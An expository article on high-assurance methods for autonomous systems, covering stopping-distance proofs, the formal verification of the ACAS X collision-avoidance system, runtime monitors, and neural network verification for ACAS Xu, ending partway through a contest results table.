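# High-assurance methods for autonomous systems and how far they scale to general AI

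## What high assurance means for autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without anyone approving each one, such as a driverless car, a drone, or an AI agent with access to a company's files. High assurance is strong evidence, which outsiders can check, that such a system will stay within stated limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines assurance as justified confidence that a system works as intended, based on evidence its developers gathered while building it. The confidence required depends on the industry. In commercial aviation, designers must deal with every failure more likely than "extremely improbable", a term that means about one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

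### Testing and proof

The plainest way to gather evidence is to run the system and count the failures. For rare failures this takes an enormous amount of running. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how much for driverless cars. If a car gets through any given mile without a fatal crash with probability R, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, a fleet therefore needs

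n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

miles with no fatal crash at all. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Matching that rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million clean miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real fleets will have some fatal crashes, and then the requirement goes up: estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million clean miles are enough there. At 95% confidence the formula comes to roughly three divided by the failure rate, which means that aviation's one-in-a-billion standard would call for some three billion flight hours without the failure.

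A large enough fleet can drive 275 million miles, but the resulting evidence applies to the software version that drove them, on those roads, among people who behaved as they did at the time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes extending mathematical guarantees to general AI, gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. The old safety record might then no longer be a reliable guide.

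One failed test shows that a system is unsafe, but passing tests cannot prove that a moving machine is safe. Such a machine has infinitely many possible states, and Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many of them untried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made much the same point about ordinary programs. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that functions with finitely many inputs are an exception, because a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. This exception does not cover speeds and distances, which can take infinitely many values.

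Formal verification relies on proof instead of a sample of test cases. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and an exact statement of what it must never do, then prove that no behaviour of the model violates the statement, usually with a computer checking each step. For a car, the proof covers every speed and distance in the model, including those nobody would have thought to test. Because the proof covers nothing outside the model, testing is still needed to find out whether the real car behaves as the model does.

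### The braking example

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away. Its brakes slow it at rate B, its engine speeds it up at rate A, and its controller decides every T seconds whether to brake or accelerate. The car must never hit the obstacle, so d must never fall below zero.

A controller that checks only d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to an obstacle, and acts when d gets small may act too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The controller needs a condition that also rules out states like this one.

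Braking from speed v takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/2B before it stops. It stops in time exactly when that distance is no more than d:

v² ≤ 2Bd

In Platzer's stopping condition, braking keeps the car clear of the obstacle exactly when the condition holds. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) with B = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop.

Accelerating takes more room, because the next chance to brake comes up to T seconds later. By then the speed is v + AT and the car has used up vT + AT²/2 of its distance. The stopping condition has to hold in that new state:

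(v + AT)² ≤ 2B(d − vT − AT²/2)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives the acceleration condition:

v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2vT) ≤ 2Bd

With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car covers 2.01 m during the period and reaches 20.2 m/s, then needs another 40.8 m to stop. So the controller may accelerate only when the car is at least 42.8 m away. Between 40 m and 42.8 m, the car is safe as long as it does not accelerate.

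Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) derive the same condition for a car approaching a stop sign in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, a tutorial on a theorem prover for moving machines. They warn against adding a fixed safety margin to the stopping distance, because the extra distance needed grows with speed. For the car above, it is 1.4 m at 10 m/s, 2.8 m at 20 m/s and 5.6 m at 40 m/s, and no fixed margin is large enough for every car.

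Each condition covers at most one period ahead, yet together they keep the car safe for as long as it drives. This works because the stopping condition is an invariant, meaning that once true, it stays true at every later step. Suppose the car starts in a state where the stopping condition holds. While the car brakes, v² and 2Bd both fall at the rate 2Bv, so the inequality still holds. While it accelerates, the acceleration condition guarantees that the inequality holds when the period ends. It also holds at every moment before that, because the left-hand side only grows with the time spent accelerating. The stopping condition is therefore true again at each new decision. Whenever it is true, 2Bd cannot be negative, because v² is never negative, so the car has not hit anything.

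This argument applies whether the decision to accelerate comes from a person, a neural network or a coin toss, so long as the car accelerates only when the acceleration condition holds and brakes otherwise. The control envelope is the set of actions that the proof allows in each state. The car is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines discrete decisions with continuous motion.

### What a guarantee rests on

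The braking guarantee has three parts: a specification (d never falls below zero), a world model (the equations of motion, the values of A, B and T, and an obstacle that stands still), and evidence connecting the two, here a proof by induction. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the same idea as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M, running in the environment E, satisfies the property P. Writing E separately makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit.

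A specification can be wrong even when a system provably meets it. For example, a car that never moves satisfies d ≥ 0. To rule this out, Platzer also proves that the car can get past any given point if the stop light is far enough away. Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that they built the system right, from validation, which is checking that they built the right system. A proof provides only verification. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told US lawmakers that there was no consensus even on how safe driverless cars on public roads should be, with some people rejecting anything short of zero risk and others willing to accept an average human driver's record.

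Errors in world models are harder to spot. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that must keep a car from exceeding a set speed. In their first model, the equations let the car move only while its speed was at or below the limit, so speeding was impossible whatever the controller did. The safety proof therefore succeeded even when they swapped in a faulty controller that always accelerates. They had to let the modelled car break the limit before a proof could show that the controller prevents speeding.

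A more ordinary error is a wrong number. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. A car that starts braking at 40 m, as the proof permits, hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, even though the mathematics is correct. Designers usually fix this by proving safety for the weakest brakes they are willing to assume. With B = 4, the car needs 50 m to stop and may accelerate only when it is at least 53 m away. The stronger guarantee therefore makes the car more cautious, even on dry roads.

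The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the specification, the world model, the sensors that measure v and d, the hardware, and the tools that produced the proof. Researchers try to limit how much of the tools must be trusted. In Platzer's approach, every proof is a chain of steps from a short list of rules. Experts can examine those rules once, and a small program called a proof checker can then check that every step of a proof is valid. Some of the tools must still be trusted. KeYmaera, the prover in the tutorial by Quesel and colleagues, passes its arithmetic to outside software such as Mathematica and Z3, and a bug there could in principle let it accept a false theorem.

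### Ways to obtain a guarantee

In design-time proof, an engineer models the controller and the system's motion as one repeating program, supplies an invariant, and uses a prover to show, before the system runs, that every run of the model from a permitted starting state stays safe. The proof does not show whether the real code stays within the model. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured that gap for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Ishii first proved that a simplified car keeps close to its planned path and arrives at each target point at about the right speed. The real controller then drove 163 routes in two simulators, and a script divided the logs into stretches, each ending at one target point, and checked every stretch against the model's constraints. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car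 met the constraints and reached the target in 83.9% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one. No stretch met the constraints and then missed its target, as the proof implies. But the remaining 16% and 23% fell outside what the proof covers, and tightening the position tolerance to 0.05 m cut the covered share to 63.9% and 43.7%. The theorem also covers only path-following and does not account for other traffic.

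Runtime assurance checks safety while the system is operating. In the braking example, a monitor would test the acceleration condition ten times a second and apply the brakes whenever the driver asked for an acceleration that failed it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified backup controller takes over from an unverified one. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the safety check does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when the main controller is a neural network. The monitor needs accurate readings of v and d, and the system needs a backup action that works. For a car that action is braking, but for many other systems it is far less obvious. Hobbs and colleagues present the method as a supplement to confidence in the main controller, not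 a substitute for it.

Program synthesis automatically searches for a program that meets a given specification. The stop-sign tutorial contains a small example. Quesel and colleagues gave KeYmaera a controller with the acceleration test left blank, so the car could accelerate at any time, and the proof failed. One of the goals KeYmaera could not close was the formula B ≥ v²/(2(S − p)), where S is the position of the sign and p that of the car. This is the stopping condition rearranged, so the prover had in effect derived the missing rule, though a person still had to pick it out and build a controller around it. KeYmaera also produced a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the sign travels at 986 units per unit of time. No such car exists, but the stated assumptions did not exclude it. Full synthesis automates the loop of proposing a program, checking it and trying again. When the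 check is a proof, the resulting program is as trustworthy as a hand-written one with the same proof. The specification matters more in synthesis, though, because a search can return a controller that meets a safety requirement by never moving the car.

### What it means for a method to scale

If the braking car uses a camera and a neural network to estimate d, it already has most of the difficulties of larger systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sorts these into five challenges. Environment modelling is hard because the designer does not know who else will be on the road or what they will do. Formal specification is hard because nobody can write an exact definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. System modelling is hard because the network is huge and may change as it learns. The other two challenges are computational engines, which are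 solvers that can handle problems of this size, and correct-by-construction design, which uses methods that produce a proof of correctness along with the system.

A claim that some method "scales" may concern only one of these difficulties, and it helps to keep four senses of the word apart.

A proof about the inside of a neural network gets harder as the network grows, but verifying a monitor that checks only its outputs does not. For example, a monitor that checks a neural network driver's acceleration uses the same formula whether the network has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

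Another is the complexity of the surroundings, which does affect the monitor. The obstacle in the example stood still on a straight road. If it moves, or there are two of them, or the road bends, the world model needs more variables, and so does every condition derived from it. The exact method KeYmaera uses for arithmetic has a worst-case running time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Quesel and colleagues mention a realistic model of braking, with terms for torque, mass, friction and air drag, that would add five variables. They used a single variable instead, the weakest braking force to assume. Simplifications like this keep proofs feasible but make the system overly cautious, as in the wet-road example.

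Open-ended tasks pose a different problem, and more computing power does little to solve it. "Do not hit the obstacle" translates into d ≥ 0, but "drive considerately" has no such translation, and neither does most of what people ask of a general-purpose AI assistant. Even a method that can handle enormous networks and busy surroundings cannot prove a property that nobody can state formally.

The last sense is labour per proof. No algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems, so people have to help. In *KeYmaera X*, a tutorial on KeYmaera's successor, Fulton (2017) explains that users must supply the model and sometimes help with the proof. Proofs also need upkeep. Ishii began from a published model with machine-checked proofs, but had to prove the properties again from scratch because those proofs relied on features that later versions of KeYmaera X had dropped. Language models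 may reduce this labour considerably. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) applies them to KeYmaera X, and one of the proofs in progress that it prints depends on the stopping condition derived above.

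## The hybrid-systems proof for the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

The braking car has one stationary obstacle and a controller that fits on one line. ACAS X has to deal with two aircraft moving in three dimensions, and its controller is mostly a table of over 38 million points produced by optimisation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems track nearby traffic and, when another aircraft gets too close, instruct the pilot to climb or descend. Neither gives instructions to turn.

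TCAS works from the geometry of the two flight paths. The designers of ACAS X instead wrote a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each possible action. It includes the probabilities that either aircraft climbs, descends or turns, with or without an advisory to the pilot. A near-collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, since needless alarms distract pilots. An optimiser then computes a table of scores, one for each action at every point on a grid of situations. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the scores at the grid points around the current situation and picks the best action. It has 16 advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb", and a "clear of conflict" state that requires no action from the pilot. Corrections called online scores account for factors outside the table, such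 as the ground or a second aircraft that also carries ACAS X.

No proof can show that an aircraft with ACAS X never collides, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude can be so close that no manoeuvre will separate them. Checking the table directly, point by point, is also impractical. The table has two parts, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, which combine into about 649 billion situations. From each one the flight can continue in infinitely many ways, because pilots react at different speeds and climb at different rates.

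Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, avoided both problems by working in two steps. They first proved, without using the table, in which situations a pilot can safely follow each advisory. Then they compared those situations with the advisories the table produces. The team, which included Platzer, worked closely with the ACAS X developers, and the FAA sponsored the research.

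### The safe region of an advisory

The specification is that no near mid-air collision occurs, where a near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are both within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must therefore stay out of a flat, puck-shaped region around the pilot's own aircraft.

Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot model assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the figures are 3 seconds and g/3. If the pilot reacts at once, the slowest climb that still counts as obeying is a parabola followed by a straight line. Let hₜ be the height that this slowest climb gains on the intruder in t seconds, r the horizontal distance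 between the aircraft, v their closing speed and h the intruder's height above the pilot's aircraft. The intruder is in the advisory's safe region if, at every time t from now on,

|r − vt| > 500 or h − hₜ < −100.

In words, the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the aircraft. An intruder far above does not meet this condition, because a pilot who climbs faster than instructed is still following the instruction and could hit the intruder.

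Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, closing head-on at 800 feet per second, and one receives a climb advisory. Accelerating at g/4, it reaches 1,500 feet per minute in 3.1 seconds and gains 39 feet, then takes another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 feet needed to be 100 feet above the intruder. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,950 feet away, a little under a mile. The pilot's reaction time can greatly increase this distance, because during the delay the model allows any vertical acceleration up to g/3, including downward. After five seconds of downward acceleration at g/3, the aircraft has lost 134 feet and is descending at 54 feet per second. It is not 100 feet above the intruder until almost 30 seconds after the advisory, so the required distance grows to about 4.6 miles.

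This calculation takes place in a single vertical plane, but real encounters are three-dimensional. If both aircraft fly straight, the intruder's path on a map centred on the pilot's aircraft is a straight line. There is no danger if this line misses the 500-foot circle. If it crosses the circle, the encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a narrower puck, of radius √(500² − n²), where n is the line's distance from the centre. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues also proved this equivalence in KeYmaera.

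### The formula and its proof

Differential dynamic logic, the language of KeYmaera, describes a hybrid system as a small program. The statement x := ∗ gives x an arbitrary value, ?F stops any run in which F is false, ∪ is a free choice between two branches, and a star repeats what comes before it any number of times. A differential equation can run for any length of time. The formula p → [α] q then means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every run of program α. The ACAS X theorem has this form and takes up eight lines:

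- Lines 1 and 2 are the starting condition. The constants have sensible signs, and the intruder is in the safe region of the initial advisory.
- Line 3 opens the loop and lets ACAS X do nothing, which leaves the current advisory in place.
- Line 4 is the alternative, in which ACAS X picks any target vertical speed and any direction, up or down.
- Line 5 tests whether the intruder is in the safe region of that new advisory. If so, the advisory goes to the pilot.
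- Line 6 gives the aircraft an arbitrary vertical acceleration.
- Line 7 is the flight itself. The horizontal distance shrinks at the closing speed, and the relative height changes with the vertical speed, which changes with the acceleration. Flight continues only while the pilot obeys, either by having reached the target speed or by accelerating towards it at g/4 or more.
- Line 8 repeats all this any number of times and states the conclusion: the aircraft are more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically.

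The option to do nothing in line 3 keeps the program from getting stuck when no new advisory passes the test. In this logic a run that gets stuck counts as safe, so without that option a safety proof could succeed without showing that the real system is safe, as with the cruise control that could not speed.

The safe region is the invariant, as the stopping condition was for the car. While the pilot obeys, the aircraft stays on or above the slowest climb, so an intruder that started in the safe region is also in the region recomputed from the new position. A new advisory must pass the test in line 5, so the intruder starts in that advisory's safe region too. The safe-region formula at t = 0 rules out a near-collision now. A second theorem adds a clock for the pilot's delay. It also covers "clear of conflict", which is safe if some advisory will still be safe one second later, when ACAS X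 can next issue one.

The safe-region formula quantifies over every future time, so a computer cannot evaluate it by plugging in numbers. Algorithms can remove such quantifiers automatically, but the resulting formula is often huge and unreadable. Jeannin and colleagues instead derived the region's boundary by hand, found at most four inequalities for each advisory, and used KeYmaera to prove that these describe exactly the same region as the original formula.

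### Comparing the proof with the table

The inequalities let a grid point be checked with a little arithmetic, without tracing the trajectories that could follow, which made an exhaustive comparison feasible. A first check, on a July 2014 version of the table called run 12, covered 4,461,600 head-on situations with no earlier advisory. The table's advisory failed the test in 44,306 of them. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was already too close for any advisory to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been safe.

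The 2015 comparison covered run 13 and all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the researchers classed 97.7% of the points as "safe or unresolvable". The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another one was. With no delay, the split was 97.6% to 2.4%. The published totals combine safe and unresolvable points, so the safe share alone is somewhat below 97.7%, by an unknown amount. These percentages are shares of grid points, not of flying time, and the points lie closer together where the danger is greater.

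In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the two are closing head-on at 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When they meet, after 22 seconds, the pilot's aircraft is some 1,000 feet above the other. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off in about 6 seconds, having gained 155 feet, while the intruder keeps descending and passes 67 feet underneath, so the advisory itself causes a near-collision. The cause was largely a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers set about improving.

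In other counterexamples, ACAS X issues no advisory. In one, an intruder is almost directly overhead, 1,000 feet above the aircraft and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot happens to start climbing during the next second, even an immediate instruction to descend comes too late.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples would do no harm in practice, because the model assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often strengthens or reverses its first one. The check could also miss problems, because it covered only the grid points. Between them, interpolation can make an advisory come out best in the middle of a cell even though it is best at none of the corners. The developers had also found some of the same problems by simulation. Unlike simulation, the comparison covered every grid point, and its safe regions do not depend on the table, so the team could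 reuse them on every new version. Researchers have since trained neural networks to replace the table, and verifying these networks is a separate problem.

### What the straight-line model leaves out

The theorem assumes that both aircraft's positions and velocities are known perfectly, that the intruder keeps a constant speed, heading and rate of climb, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. The comparison also ignores the online scores. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is reasonable for traffic as a whole but weaker for the last half-minute before a possible collision, when the other pilot has a strong reason to maneuver.

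Small departures from the model's assumptions can break the guarantee. At the edge of the safe region the margin is exactly 100 feet, so a 50-foot error in an altitude reading uses up half of it. If the intruder's pilot starts the same climb at the same moment, the aircraft stay level with each other and never reach 100 feet of vertical separation. A turn by either aircraft changes the closing speed and therefore the time available. The 2015 model also excludes encounters in which both aircraft have collision-avoidance systems, the most common case between airliners. In 2002 two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, although TCAS had given instructions to both crews.

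In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped the assumption that the intruder is passive. They modelled the encounter as a game in which one player flies the pilot's aircraft and the other flies the intruder adversarially within its limits. They proved in KeYmaera X that the first player has a winning strategy whenever the advisory satisfies a safe-region condition. In their most complete model, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a bound c, and ACAS X can follow one advisory with another.

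The more general theorem requires the pilot's aircraft to be capable of the advisory's acceleration plus c, so an ordinary climb advisory calls for g/2 against an intruder that can accelerate at g/4. The 2015 theorem guarantees that every way of obeying a safe advisory avoids the collision, but the 2022 theorem guarantees only that some way of flying does, and the pilot has to find it. Only the simplest model, in which the pilot follows a single advisory forever, covers an intruder that turns.

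### From a proof to a runtime check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that a proof about a model no longer guarantees safety once the real aircraft stops behaving like the model. Their method turns a verified model into a monitor that checks during operation whether the model still fits.

The monitor is an arithmetic formula over two successive sets of sensor readings, and it is true only if some run of the model leads from the first set to the second. Differential dynamic logic can express this directly because, alongside [α] q, it has ⟨α⟩ q, which means that at least one run of α ends with q true. ModelPlex starts from such a statement and rewrites it until no program or differential equation remains. Each step is part of a KeYmaera X proof, so the monitor comes with a proof of its correctness.

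Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank. A controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the tank, which holds m litres, must not overflow. If the level is x, the proof allows any flow from −1 litre per second up to (m − x)/ε. If a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and the controller acts every 4 seconds, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. The monitor would reject a command of 0.8, and a verified fallback would take over. The monitor also checks that the level changes as the model predicts. After 4 seconds at 0.25 litres per second the level should be 99 litres, and if the sensor reads 99.5, water is getting in some other way and the proof no longer applies. The fallback is certain to work only if there is a known bound on how far reality can depart from the model. Without one, the monitor still detects the mismatch at the next reading, but by then it may be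 too late to prevent an overflow.

The safe regions of ACAS X are a control envelope of this kind, and Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers three ways to build them into the system. The optimiser could give a prohibitive score to any advisory outside its safe region, a new online score could do the same in flight, or a ModelPlex-style monitor could check each final advisory and replace any unsafe one. The monitor gives the strongest guarantee but adds a component. Unlike the car's monitor, which can always fall back on braking, it has a fallback only while some advisory is still safe. If the intruder starts to turn, the monitor can detect at the next reading that the model has failed, but by then there may be no provably safe advisory left.

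A monitor is also a formula that must be turned into running code, and an error in that step would undo the proof. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carried proofs from KeYmaera X down to verified executable programs and tested them on off-the-shelf robots. They also checked KeYmaera X itself in a second prover, Isabelle/HOL, which reduces what must be trusted without proof. The main remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors test as the robot runs.

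### ACAS X and its proofs in 2026

In 2015 the FAA planned to have ACAS X operating by around 2020. In 2026 the US Congress was still debating what collision-avoidance equipment aircraft must carry, after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* reported that the House bill included provisions on ACAS Xa, which Jeannin and colleagues analysed, and on ACAS Xr, the helicopter version. A revised text would have required collision-avoidance systems on airplanes by the end of 2031, according to Newsmax's *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026). In November lawmakers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In, which shows crews the traffic around them, but Congress had yet to pass the law.

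The crash also shows a limit unrelated to physics, since a proof that every advisory is safe does not help where the system issues none. The airliner's collision warning system worked as designed but gave no instructions to manoeuvre because of its built-in altitude limits, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The safe regions do not account for the ground, and the 2015 comparison did not include the online scores that do.

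Outside aviation, KeYmaera X remains in use, as Ishii's work on Autoware and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) show. The proofs still take a lot of labour. Cleaveland and colleagues counted the steps in the scripts that guide KeYmaera X through each of their proofs, and timed how long the prover took to check them:

| What the model covers | What the intruder may do | Script steps | Checking time |
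| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One advisory, followed for ever | Fly straight | 163 | 18 s |
| One advisory, followed for ever | Change vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| One advisory, followed for ever | Turn | 242 | 35 s |
| One advisory, for a limited time | Fly straight | 540 | 112 s |
| One advisory, for a limited time | Change vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
| One advisory, then another | Fly straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
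| One advisory, then another | Change vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

Letting ACAS X change its advisory once made the proof scripts several times longer, a much larger increase than letting the intruder manoeuvre. The last proof is shorter than the one before it only because the team had learned from the earlier attempt. Cleaveland and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers, since a prover's user can trade manual steps for computing time. Much of the manual work was breaking arithmetic into pieces the solver could handle, by splitting cases, supplying values and discarding irrelevant assumptions.

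Language models look well suited to that part of the job, because they can try one split after another and KeYmaera X rejects any invalid proof. There is clear room for better guesses, since only 279 of the 886 seconds the solver spent on arithmetic in the longest proof went to successful attempts. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* pursues this kind of automation, so a similar proof would probably take less human work today than it did in 2022. It is hard to say how much less, because the safe regions and winning strategies took more insight than the arithmetic did.

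*Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) addresses the other half of the work, writing the equations of motion. The prover offers much less protection here, because if an AI gets the equations wrong, a proof about them can still succeed, as it did for the cruise control. Someone who understands aircraft therefore still has to read the model. For the 2015 theorem, that means reading eight lines and the definition of the safe region.

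## Verifying the neural networks of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It advises turns instead of climbs and descents, and its lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

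The networks save memory, but they can't be checked by the method described in the last section. Jeannin and colleagues could compare the ACAS X table with their safe regions one grid point at a time, whereas a network gives an output for every point in a continuous range. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Neural network verification instead tries to prove that a network's outputs meet a condition for every input in a given range. The 45 networks became the field's standard test problem because they are small and have a practical use.

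### Why the problem is hard

Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum z of the values in the layer before it and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is either on and passes z along unchanged, or off and outputs zero. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check whether any input that produces those states breaks the specification. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

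As Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017), the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Here the solution is an input that breaks the specification, and anyone can check it by running the network. The proof of hardness turns 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to be true, and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

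1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each clause equals 1 if any of its conditions is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the verifier must determine whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A fast way to verify networks would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Whether either can be done in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

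### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a linear-programming algorithm unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and break the specification. At first, some units' outputs will not match their inputs. Reluplex repairs these mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into one case where a unit is on and one where it is off only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. Once a range lies entirely above or below zero, the unit's state is known and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

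Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Two of these state that the network never outputs "clear of conflict", each for a different situation with an intruder directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another concerns the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It held on 41 networks, which took an average of 2.7 hours each to check, and the checks on the other four ran out of time.

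Two properties failed. One network gave advice that disagreed with the original table, which confirmed a discrepancy the developers had already seen in simulation and planned to fix by retraining. The other property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and the team concluded that this was acceptable. It took human judgement to decide that the specification was, in effect, wrong.

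Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a sound result.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers first compute bounds on the output and split cases only when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1, its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the specification requires that y never exceed 1.5.

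Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a bound. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it allows both units to be large at once, which cannot happen. Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x is positive, the second unit is off and y = x. If x is negative, the first is off and y = −x. Either way y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

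Linear bound propagation reaches the same answer here without a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. ReLU(z) is also at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, and the choice of α affects the lower bound on y. Slopes of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, which only guarantees y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The best tools choose these slopes by gradient ascent.

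In deeper networks, the looseness in each layer's bounds carries over into the next, and linear bounds are usually not exact. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a unit whose state is still unknown and creates one branch with the unit on and another with it off. It recomputes the bounds in each branch, discards any branch where they prove the specification, and splits the rest again. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Graphics processors can work on many branches in parallel, which accounts for much of the speed-up since Reluplex. When a network has only a few inputs, as those of ACAS Xu do, the verifier can also split the input ranges themselves.

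The tightness of the bounds depends on both the network and the method. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical work showing that interval bounds can be precise enough if one is free to choose the network, though the resulting network is probably exponentially large. In practice, researchers train networks to have tight bounds and accept some loss of accuracy.

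### The 2026 verification contest

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which verification tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, and a tool solved one by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%.

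Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to 47. The 186 include a property on which Reluplex had run out of time. These networks are therefore no longer much of a challenge, and the contest now includes far larger ones. Here is how α,β-CROWN did on some of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved |
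| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
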